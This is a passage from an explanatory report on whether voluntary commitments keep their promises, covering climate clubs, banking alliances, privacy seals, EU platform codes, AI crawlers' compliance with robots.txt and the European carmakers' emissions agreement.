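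It is less clear how much the programme itself reduced the early joiners' emissions. These utilities had higher regulatory costs and operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws. The researchers used such traits to predict which utilities would join early, then tested whether the predicted early joiners cut their emissions more. They accounted for some state policies, such as requirements to use renewable energy. But if greener politics also pushed utilities towards cleaner power in ways the researchers did not measure, then politics caused some of the fall in emissions.

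Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners put up with the free riders because they themselves were more visible and under more political pressure, so leaving would have attracted attention and might have brought down the whole agreement.

### Whether stricter programmes do better

Responsible Care before 2005, 33/50 and Climate Challenge all relied on goodwill, so their results are weak evidence about programmes with firmer rules. King and Lenox point to one that seems to have worked. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects its members' reactors. It has twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a reactor to shut down. But the nuclear industry has few companies and less competition than most, so other industries may find this hard to copy.

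In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. Most earlier studies had looked at one programme at a time and so could not compare different sets of rules. Flankova and colleagues classified programmes by governance quality, which they define as the rigour of a programme's internal mechanisms. Members of better-governed programmes made greater improvements in both environmental and financial performance.

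By contrast, an earlier analysis by Darnall and Sides, which pooled nine studies published between 1999 and 2007, found disappointing results. They blamed weak goals and members that took the credit without following the rules, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Flankova and colleagues' result suggests that such failures come from how a programme is run and are not inevitable.

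The 23 programmes should be compared with caution because they differ in more than governance, including the industries they cover and the pressure governments put on them. A strict programme may also attract companies that were already improving, and pooling many studies doesn't remove that bias if the original studies shared it. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 also shows that better checking is not enough without a demanding standard. Andrew King, an early critic of Responsible Care, writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use the power of campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

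### The rise and fall of the banking alliance

The most ambitious recent attempt at a climate club was the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks started in April 2021 with the backing of the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, they had to set their first targets for 2030 or earlier, consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. They also had to report on progress every year. These rules were much more specific than those of Climate Challenge, but a bank that missed its targets faced no fine.

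*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses European lending records to compare banks that had made net zero commitments with banks that had not. Banks with large loans to polluting industries were more likely to commit, much as dirtier chemical companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After committing, they did not reduce their lending to these industries any more than other banks did, or charge them higher interest. Their customers also became no more likely to set climate targets of their own, although banks often say that they can achieve more by keeping polluting customers and pressing them to change.

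The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025. Republican state attorneys general had earlier investigated them over their membership, which had become a liability as well as an asset. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align their targets with 1.5°C. Potoski and Prakash had warned that a programme might build a reputation on strict rules and then weaken them. Even with the weaker rules, HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

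Some of the banking alliance's most visible members left first, whereas those in Climate Challenge had stayed, and free riders had benefited from their reputation. The banks that remained in the alliance had less and less reputation to share.

Large banks were doing little by the time the alliance closed. That month, London School of Economics researchers reported on 36 of the world's biggest banks in TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025). None had committed to end all support for new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61 percent had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas* reports that the average bank met only 18 percent of the centre's 77 indicators. Few scores had changed since the previous year, and most of those had got worse.

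The retreat continued in 2026, when none of the 36 banks set a new target for 2030 and some cancelled existing commitments, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026). Banks that already had 2030 targets would have had less reason to add more, but few had targets for sectors such as coal, chemicals and food. The closure of the alliance can't be the only cause, because the TPI Centre found that banks had been lowering their ambitions for three years.

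### Benefits outside the club

Supporters of voluntary programmes argue that comparing members with non-members misses part of the benefit. Members hold workshops, publish guides and train their suppliers, and competitors can copy a cleaner process without joining. Suppose a programme leads its members to cut emissions by 10 percent, and non-members cut theirs by 5 percent by copying them. The comparison would show an effect of about 5 percent. If non-members matched the full cut, it would show no effect.

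This objection is strongest against Vidovic and Khanna's comparison of plants within the same company, because those plants may well share engineers and methods. It is less convincing for Responsible Care. The American chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and progress sped up after the programme began, but almost entirely among non-members. If members had been teaching the rest of the industry, their own progress should have sped up at least as much.

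King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may instead have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it. That would be a real benefit, but the programme was meant to improve its members. The Duke Chronicle reported that Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

Programmes may also change what managers regard as normal. This could take longer than most studies last and affect companies in every group a study compares. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing whole industries. If a programme spreads good practice, emissions should fall faster in its industry than in similar industries without a programme, even at companies that never joined.

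Until somebody finds such an effect, the case for these programmes rests largely on their low cost. A government that expects only modest gains may reasonably think a cheap programme worth trying. But researchers who reviewed case studies of voluntary programmes for Resources found it hard to argue for them "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior".

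## Whether digital companies keep their promises on privacy and content

Researchers can often test a digital promise without the company's help, whereas climate researchers mostly have to start from figures that companies supply. They can give a website a new email address and count the spam, report an illegal post and see whether it disappears, or change the rules on their own site and watch which visitors obey. But many digital promises concern what a company does with data on its own servers, which outsiders can't check unless the company lets them.

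### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit that let websites display its seal if they met its privacy requirements. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether visitors could rely on the seal to identify trustworthy sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found, to trace junk mail to the site responsible. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two seal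 programmes.

| Sites | Number | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to fail as sites without it. They still did worse when Edelman adjusted for popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more thoroughly. Its members had a lower failure rate, though three failures are too few to show that they were safer than average. The thorough checks also made the programme slow and small, and it later closed to new applicants.

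A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe's seal appeared on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17 percent) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38 percent). By Bayes' rule, a visitor who saw the seal should have lowered the odds that the site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1, though most certified sites were still trustworthy.

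A privacy seal, like membership of an industry club, is worth most to companies that customers would not otherwise trust. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Strict checks would keep untrustworthy sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years.

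Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to stop trusting the seal, so later members could benefit from the reputation of the respectable companies that joined first. The share of certified sites that failed rose from zero in 1998 to 3.4 percent in January 2006. This trend is rougher evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman had to judge past members by their current behaviour.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. Edelman had named four certified sites as examples of bad conduct. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, that a third was on its list because of a database error, and that the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification.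 Edelman (2006) accepted that the two had left. Even if all four were among the 50 failures, the failure rate without them would be 5 percent.

TRUSTe's objection about privacy is stronger, because its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to safe websites, but it is weaker evidence of whether members followed their privacy policies. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in the paper.

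TRUSTe's own promise was easier to judge. It told the public that it rechecked every member each year, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certifications, in a settlement that the FTC (2015) made final the following March. TRUSTe (2014) replied that it had missed fewer than 10 percent of the reviews due, all for clients on multi-year contracts, and had since fixed the process.

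Visitors to a certified site could not tell that a review had been missed. In a blog post on the case, the FTC calls what websites say about privacy a "credence claim", meaning one that consumers cannot check for themselves. Consumers therefore rely on seals, and a certifier's failure to carry out its own checks can go unnoticed for seven years.

### False claims of membership in Safe Harbor

European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, including the United States. Under the Safe Harbor scheme, agreed in 2000, an American company could receive the data if it declared to the US Department of Commerce every year that it followed seven privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC could act against a company that broke its declaration.

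The Department of Commerce published a list of Safe Harbor members, so anyone could check it against what companies said on their websites. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, did this for Galexia, an Australian consultancy. The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members. Only 348 of these passed a basic test of one of the seven principles, the one requiring members to offer consumers an independent and affordable way to settle disputes. Many had no accessible privacy policy, or had one that never mentioned Safe Harbor.

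Another 206 organisations claimed to be members when they were not. More than half of these claims were over a year out of date. Seal programmes such as TRUSTe's had accredited 36 of the 206 as current members, so a consumer who checked with those programmes would have found the same mistake.

Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told the European Parliament that the number of false claims of membership had risen to 331 in 2010 and 427 in 2013. But the scheme was growing faster. Current membership had roughly tripled to 3,246, according to the European Commission's *On the Functioning of the Safe Harbour* (2013), so false claims had fallen from about 16 to 12 percent of all claims of membership. Connolly counted fewer than 3,000 members and put the share at one in seven.

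The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a think tank with corporate privacy officers on its advisory board, defended the Safe Harbor scheme. It found 446 lapsed members whose privacy policies still mentioned Safe Harbor. Only 294 of them clearly claimed to be current members, and 180 of the 294 had lapsed more than a year earlier. Some companies may have forgotten to renew or paid the fee late. The think tank argued that a lapsed certificate does not show that a company mishandled anyone's data, and that the FTC could still enforce the promise in the company's privacy policy.

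Nobody had shown that the companies handled data well, either. The Department of Commerce read their privacy policies but did not fully evaluate their practices. According to the European Commission, the department does not seem to have removed any company from the list because of a compliance problem found by its own checks. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed to the small number of complaints, such as the eight eligible cases that the Better Business Bureau handled in 2012. But people rarely complain about a misuse of data they can't see, and some companies had chosen arbitrators that charged hundreds of dollars an hour.

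The FTC brought ten Safe Harbor cases between 2009 and 2012, most of them about expired memberships. Enforcement then increased, and Loeb & Loeb's *Have You Had Your Annual Checkup?* (2015), a law firm's note, counted more than two dozen recent actions and 13 further proposed settlements. Two months later the European Court of Justice struck down the decision behind the scheme, mainly because of concerns about American surveillance. By then the audits had produced good evidence about false claims of membership, but almost none about how members used Europeans' data.

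### How quickly platforms removed hate speech

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove the content where necessary. Instagram, TikTok and several others joined later.

The Commission tested the promise by asking charities and public bodies across Europe to report posts that they considered illegal. Over several weeks they recorded how quickly each platform responded and whether the post came down. The first round had about 600 reports and the seventh about 3,600. The Commission published these results:

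| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Taken together, the companies missed their target in the first round and met it in every later one. They still met it in 2022, when they had become much slower, because the target was "most", which means anything over half. The companies also differed widely, with YouTube removing about 90 percent of the reported posts in the last round and Twitter about 45 percent.

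The removal rate is harder to interpret because the companies never promised to delete every reported post. They judged posts against their own rules first and then, where necessary, against national law, so a company that refused to remove a post may have honestly disagreed with the organisation that reported it. A platform that deleted every reported post would score 100 percent, even if many of those posts were lawful.

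The early improvement cannot be credited entirely to the code, either. The biggest gains came around 2017, when Germany passed a law that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to deal with reports of illegal content. The later decline came without any change to the text of the code, which suggests that the companies' effort depended on something else.

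### The disinformation code and X's departure

Promises about disinformation are harder to test this way because much disinformation is legal and people disagree about what counts. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a European code of practice on disinformation in 2018. They promised to cut off advertising revenue for sites that spread it, label political advertising and close fake accounts. They reported on their own progress. When the European Commission assessed the code in 2020, it criticised the code for lacking common definitions and indicators, so nobody could properly compare the companies.

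A revised version of the code in 2022 had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and required large platforms to report every six months in a common format. Signatories could still choose which commitments to accept. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023. The company, soon renamed X, has preferred to rely on Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts.

That September, a pilot study for the code found that disinformation was easier to find on X than on the other platforms tested. This is weak evidence about the effect of leaving the code, because the study covered only three countries at a single point in time, and X may already have ranked last before it left. X's departure does show that a voluntary code can do little about a member that wants to leave.

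### What changed when the codes joined the Digital Services Act

The hate speech code became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in January 2025, and the disinformation code followed in July. Companies may still decline to sign, so this stops short of codification. But a very large platform that signs must now pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has kept its commitments under the codes as well as its duties under the law.

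The law also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, whether or not they have signed a code. Following a code can help a platform show that it complies, and the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but missing a target in a code is not enough by itself to bring a fine. X still isn't a member of the disinformation code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data. The codes depend on outside tests, which researchers cannot run without that access.

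The new hate speech code, which X did sign, is stricter about speed. Members promise to do their best to review at least two-thirds of the reports from designated monitors within 24 hours. The 64 percent recorded in 2022 would have been slightly below that target.

Some companies cut back their commitments on disinformation before they were audited. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube videos. The code envisaged this, but Google thought it unsuitable for its services. An audit covers only the commitments a company still subscribes to, so a good result in 2026 could partly reflect the removal of some commitments.

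### Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. Since 1994, websites have been able to publish a small file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler should avoid. The file does not block crawlers, so it works only if their operators cooperate. The same was true of Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users across the internet. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt as a "preference signal" that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

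After ChatGPT appeared, many websites began using their robots.txt files to ask AI developers not to crawl them. In widely used sets of training data, sites that restricted AI crawlers accounted for almost none of the text in April 2023 and more than 5 percent a year later. For text from the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 13.4 percent of the 100,000 most popular websites, and 25.2 percent of the top thousand, asked OpenAI not to crawl them with GPTBot, its main crawler.

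Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested which crawlers follow a site's robots.txt file, using a busy website at their own institution, Duke University. The file at first allowed almost everything. They then made three requests in turn, each for two weeks: that crawlers wait 30 seconds between pages, that they visit only one section of the site, and that all but eight exempt crawlers stay away completely. The table shows how often some AI companies' crawlers complied.

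| Crawler | Operator promises to obey? | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 4 in 9 visits | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
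| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers generally obey strict requests less often than mild ones. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are exceptions because they all fully respected the strictest request. They scored lower on waiting, but this is a lesser failing because the official standard does not include a waiting time.

Crawlers whose operators promise to obey robots.txt were also more likely to obey it. Of the 18 such crawlers in the study, 11 complied with the complete ban at least 90 percent of the time. Among the five whose operators make no such promise, the highest compliance rate was 38 percent. An earlier, smaller test found the same pattern. Seven AI crawlers visited, and the only one that disobeyed was Bytespider, which was also the only one whose operator had not promised to obey.

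Some of the apparent failures may not be failures. Apple says that if a file gives instructions for Google's crawler and none for Applebot, Applebot will follow Google's. Google's crawler was one of the eight exemptions, so Apple was probably keeping its promise when Applebot scored 4 percent. Operators can also give their crawlers false names, and a rogue program using the name GPTBot would lower OpenAI's score. Conversely, a company could get a perfect score for its named crawler while using an anonymous one to collect the same pages.

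In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading bans on crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new sites that banned all crawlers, and reported that Perplexity could still answer questions about them. It said Perplexity had used a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another firm's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web.

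The second part of that reply has become more important as people use AI assistants to read web pages. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit, so the program's perfect score from early 2025 is a poor guide to what it does today. Kim and colleagues also found that fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, so even one that obeys the file might miss a new ban.

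### Collection and use

In these experiments, researchers can change a robots.txt file and see whether a crawler's behaviour changes with it. Most studies of climate pledges lack this advantage, because researchers cannot change a company's emissions target at will. A change in the crawler's behaviour is good evidence that it responds to the request, but does not show that the company's promise is the reason, since the company might obey anyway to avoid being blocked or sued.

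The tests also cover only the collection of pages. An AI company could keep its promise about its own crawler and still train on a page that another crawler collected. For example, a website may block GPTBot but allow CCBot, the crawler of Common Crawl, whose free copies of the web many developers use to train models. Only 9.5 percent of sites in the 2025 count blocked CCBot.

Cloudflare has tried to make robots.txt requests more precise. Its Content Signals Policy adds a line in which a site can state separate preferences for search, training AI models and supplying material for AI answers, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) explains. But a crawler leaves the same record on the site's server whether it copies a page for search or for training. Finding out which happened would require access to the developer's own files, much as an auditor needs a factory's fuel bills to check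 its emissions. Large companies commonly hire auditors for their emissions figures, but few let outsiders trace how a particular web page was used.

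## Promises made under threat of regulation

Social media companies improved most at reviewing hate speech around 2017, when Germany passed a law that threatened them with large fines. Many economists would expect this because they think companies make promises mainly to avoid something worse. Coglianese and Nash conclude from research on environmental programmes that voluntary action works best when mandatory regulation is a real possibility and the government can check what members claim.

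### What a threat is worth

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models the bargaining between a regulator and a polluter. In a simplified version, a law would cost a company L and has a probability p of passing if the two sides don't agree. The expected cost of refusing is p × L, so the company will accept any agreement that costs less than this and removes the threat. If L is $100 million, the company will spend up to $40 million when p is 0.4 but only up to $10 million when p is 0.1, although its pollution does the same harm in both cases.

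The regulator also has to gain something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law would cut pollution by 100 tons at a cost of $1 million per ton, while a company free to choose its own methods could make the same cut for $0.8 million per ton.

| Probability of the law | Cut the regulator can expect without an agreement | Most the company will spend | Cut this pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
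| 0.4 | 40 tons | $40 million | 50 tons |
| 0.1 | 10 tons | $10 million | 12.5 tons |

In the first row, both sides would rather agree on a cut of 45 tons than leave the outcome to the legislature. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier paper on the same problem, Segerson and Miceli show that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one company. A stronger threat generally leads to a larger cut.

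But even the best agreement in the table leaves 50 tons of pollution that the law would have removed. Whether people call the agreement a success or a failure will depend on whether they compare it with doing nothing or with the law.

An agreement is harder to reach with several companies than with one, because each would like the others to pay for avoiding regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target. They found that some companies still have a reason to take part, even though others will free-ride.

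The simple version also assumes that the company keeps its promise. If the regulator drops the bill as soon as the company signs, the company has little reason to spend the $40 million. The regulator therefore has to keep the threat in place for as long as the commitment runs.

### When a promise makes the law less likely

A company can also act before bargaining starts, to try to lower p, the probability of the law. If a promise reduces p from 0.4 to 0.1, it is worth $30 million to the company, whether or not pollution falls. If $5 million of advertising would reassure politicians as much as $25 million of new filters, the company is better off buying the advertising.

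*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) is more optimistic about pre-emption. In its model, consumers must pay to campaign for a law, and companies can deter them by giving them part of what they want. Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to consumers and the campaign would cost them $20 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth $31 million, the law would add only $19 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign. Consumers therefore don't campaign, and they are $1 million better off than they would have been with the law. The companies avoid the cost of the remaining measures. The working-paper version sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

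Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their toxic releases when membership of conservation groups grew. They treat that growth as a sign that regulation had become more likely, which would make the cuts evidence that threats matter. But the groups' members are also customers, neighbours and voters in local elections, so fear of a new law may not be the only reason for the cuts.

Society loses if the public overestimates what companies are doing. If consumers think they are getting $31 million of benefits but are really getting $5 million, they still call off the campaign and end up $25 million worse off than with the law. They can also lose if companies slacken after the campaign ends, because restarting it would cost another $20 million. People with no part in the campaign, such as those not yet born, may lose even when the campaigners are satisfied. *Private Politics and Public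 Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

Lyon (2003), in the magazine *Regulation*, argues that such promises are unlikely to harm the public, because citizens who find the industry's efforts inadequate can still use the resources they have saved to press for a law. This argument is good where people can see what companies do, but weaker for corporate climate targets, because the press rarely reports missed targets.

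Lyon is more critical of voluntary programmes run by the American government, which tend to appear when there is no serious threat of regulation. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes, but it dropped them by June because of political resistance. Later that year it announced a plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. With p close to zero, the bargaining model predicts that such programmes will achieve little, which fits the poor average results of Climate Challenge. Lyon also thinks they can do harm, because an industry has more reason to fight a law if it expects the alternative to be a voluntary programme with free technical help.

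### The European carmakers' agreement

The European carmakers' agreement of 1998 is a good test of these models because the threat was in writing. New cars in the European Union emitted an average of 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995. Member governments wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In 1997 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legal limits. The Commission preferred to negotiate, but in June 1998 it told Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed.

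The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) made its offer the following month. According to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), ACEA promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, a cut of about 25 percent. The 11 manufacturers shared this target and had no individual ones. Each agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute. ACEA also gave an expected range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 but did not commit to it.

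ACEA said it assumed that its promises, as long as it kept them, were a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The Commission said in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or had made too little progress by 2003, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

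The carmakers easily passed the 2003 test. Their average that year was 163 grams, below the expected range, according to the Commission's fifth annual report on the strategy (2005). They then had to cut 4.6 grams a year to reach 140 grams by 2008, but progress slowed. The European Commission (2009) reported that the average for all new cars fell by 1.2 percent in 2005, 0.6 percent in 2006 and 1.25 percent in 2007, when it reached 158 grams.

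Officials expected carmakers to miss the goal, but by a smaller margin than they did. An unnamed EU source told Just Auto (*Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*) that European carmakers would reach 145 to 148 grams in 2008. The average for all new cars that year was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). On that measure, the industry made about 70 percent of the promised cut.

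It is hard to say how much of this cut the agreement caused, because the Japanese and Korean manufacturers had made promises too, leaving no similar group without one for comparison. Much of the progress came from diesel cars, which became more efficient and took a growing share of the market. DieselNet considers the agreements an important cause of the shift to diesel. The Commission's report on 2004 called for diesel engines to emit less of other air pollutants. Cars also became heavier, which made the target harder to meet. The average new car weighed about 1,100 kg in 1995 and 1,380 kg in 2007, though the later figure covers more countries.

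The timing fits the bargaining model fairly well. Progress slowed after the carmakers passed the 2003 test, with no further checkpoint until 2008. In December 2007 the Commission proposed a law, as EUbusiness reported, and the following year ACEA's average fell by 4.7 grams. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, notes that carmakers began to introduce fuel-saving models throughout 2008, before the law passed. But progress may have slowed because the early cuts were the easiest, and 2008 was also a year of record oil prices and recession, when many buyers would have wanted a smaller car anyway.

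### What the binding law changed

In December 2008 Parliament and the member governments agreed on a law that set limits of 130 grams for 2015 and 95 grams for 2020, with a binding target for each manufacturer. The Commission stopped assessing the voluntary promises, explaining in a second report from 2009 that the law had superseded them. It therefore never officially judged whether the Japanese and Korean manufacturers had kept their promises, which still had a year to run.

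Official emissions then fell much faster. *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe*, by the clean transport research group ICCT, puts the average fall between 2000 and 2007 at 1.9 grams a year. From 2008 to 2015, average emissions fell from 153.5 grams to about 120, or nearly 5 grams a year.

Carmakers did not keep up that pace between deadlines. Average emissions rose slightly from 2017 to 2019, then fell by 12 percent in 2020, when stricter targets took effect, according to the European Environment Agency's *CO2 performance of new passenger cars in Europe*. They rose slightly again in 2024, the year before targets tightened again. The agency's provisional figures show a fall from 106.7 to 96.7 grams in 2025. Both figures come from a newer test that gives higher readings, so they can't be compared with the old targets. A manufacturer that already meets this year's limit has little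 reason to sell its cleanest models early if it will need them to meet next year's.

Critics of the carmakers' voluntary agreement on emissions can argue that it delayed regulation in Europe by a decade. Parliament had asked for legal limits in 1997, but the first ones did not fully apply until 2015, and they were weaker than the target governments had originally wanted to meet by 2010. But nobody knows whether a law could have passed in 1998. Only the Commission could propose one, and the member governments, which would have had to approve it, had asked for an agreement with the industry. The EU also tried a voluntary agreement on phone chargers before it passed a law.

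The agreement also made the eventual law easier to justify. It came with official monitoring of new cars' emissions, so the industry could not hide its failure. The monitoring was slow, though. Transport & Environment complained in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the figures for 2004 would appear some 20 months after the year ended.

### Test results and the road

All these figures come from laboratory tests, and the European Environment Agency's *Average CO2 emissions per km from new passenger cars (2000-2023)* warns that they can differ from what cars emit in use. Manufacturers can improve laboratory results with low-friction tyres or a favourable reading of the test rules, which may do little to cut emissions in ordinary driving.

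The gap between laboratory and road emissions can be large enough to change whether the law appears to have worked. If new cars emitted 15 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2008, and 40 percent more in 2015, the official fall from 153.5 to 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre would be a real fall from about 177 to 168 grams, or 5 percent instead of 22.

In January 2024 the EU's auditors found that most passenger cars in the EU still emitted as much carbon dioxide as they had 12 years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Most cars in Europe still emit the same amount of CO2* (2024). The binding law was in force for almost all of those 12 years. So, like the promise it replaced, the law let companies meet the target on paper without a matching cut in real emissions.

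The more recent improvement is more credible because it comes mainly from electric cars, which have no exhaust emissions in the laboratory or on the road. The European Commission's *Cars and vans* reports that average emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2024, and that zero-emission vehicles made up 14.5 percent of new cars in 2024. Stricter targets surely helped, but batteries also became cheaper and several governments subsidised buyers. Comparing the two periods provides good evidence that carmakers respond to legal deadlines, but weaker evidence that the law cut real emissions by as much as the official averages suggest.

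### Whether promises reduce support for a law

The pre-emption model assumes that people who want a law lose interest when companies act voluntarily. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek drastic laws, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

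Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce changes to their practices, this can increase rather than reduce public support for a law requiring the same changes. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect depended on people's politics.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tried to settle the matter with two larger experiments on more than 2,800 Americans. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the first experiment, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. Reading about the pledges had no significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. It improved participants' opinion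 of Coca-Cola, but did not make the company any better at persuading them for or against the law.

For the second experiment, the researchers chose the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect, a group of insecticides that harm bees. They used real marketing material about Walmart's efforts and added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among participants who read the material than among those who did not. The increase was about 5 points when the researchers compared the same people's answers with and without the material.

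Two opposing reactions seem to have produced this small effect. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, and people who thought so were more likely to support one. But these readers also tended to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with lower support for a law.

Kim, Macey and Underhill also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, which was borderline statistically significant.

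The best current estimate for voters is a small effect in either direction. The effect on officials and activists may differ, since Malhotra and colleagues found an effect on both groups and the later experiments tested neither. These groups also decide whether a bill gets written. The European carmakers never had to win over the public, because they were bargaining with the Commission.

### Promises that prepare the way for a law

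A promise can also make a law more likely by showing that the law would be affordable. Lyon's main example is DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, called for halving production by 1999. In March 1988 strong new evidence of the damage emerged, and DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. Two years later, governments amended the treaty to phase out CFCs by 2000.

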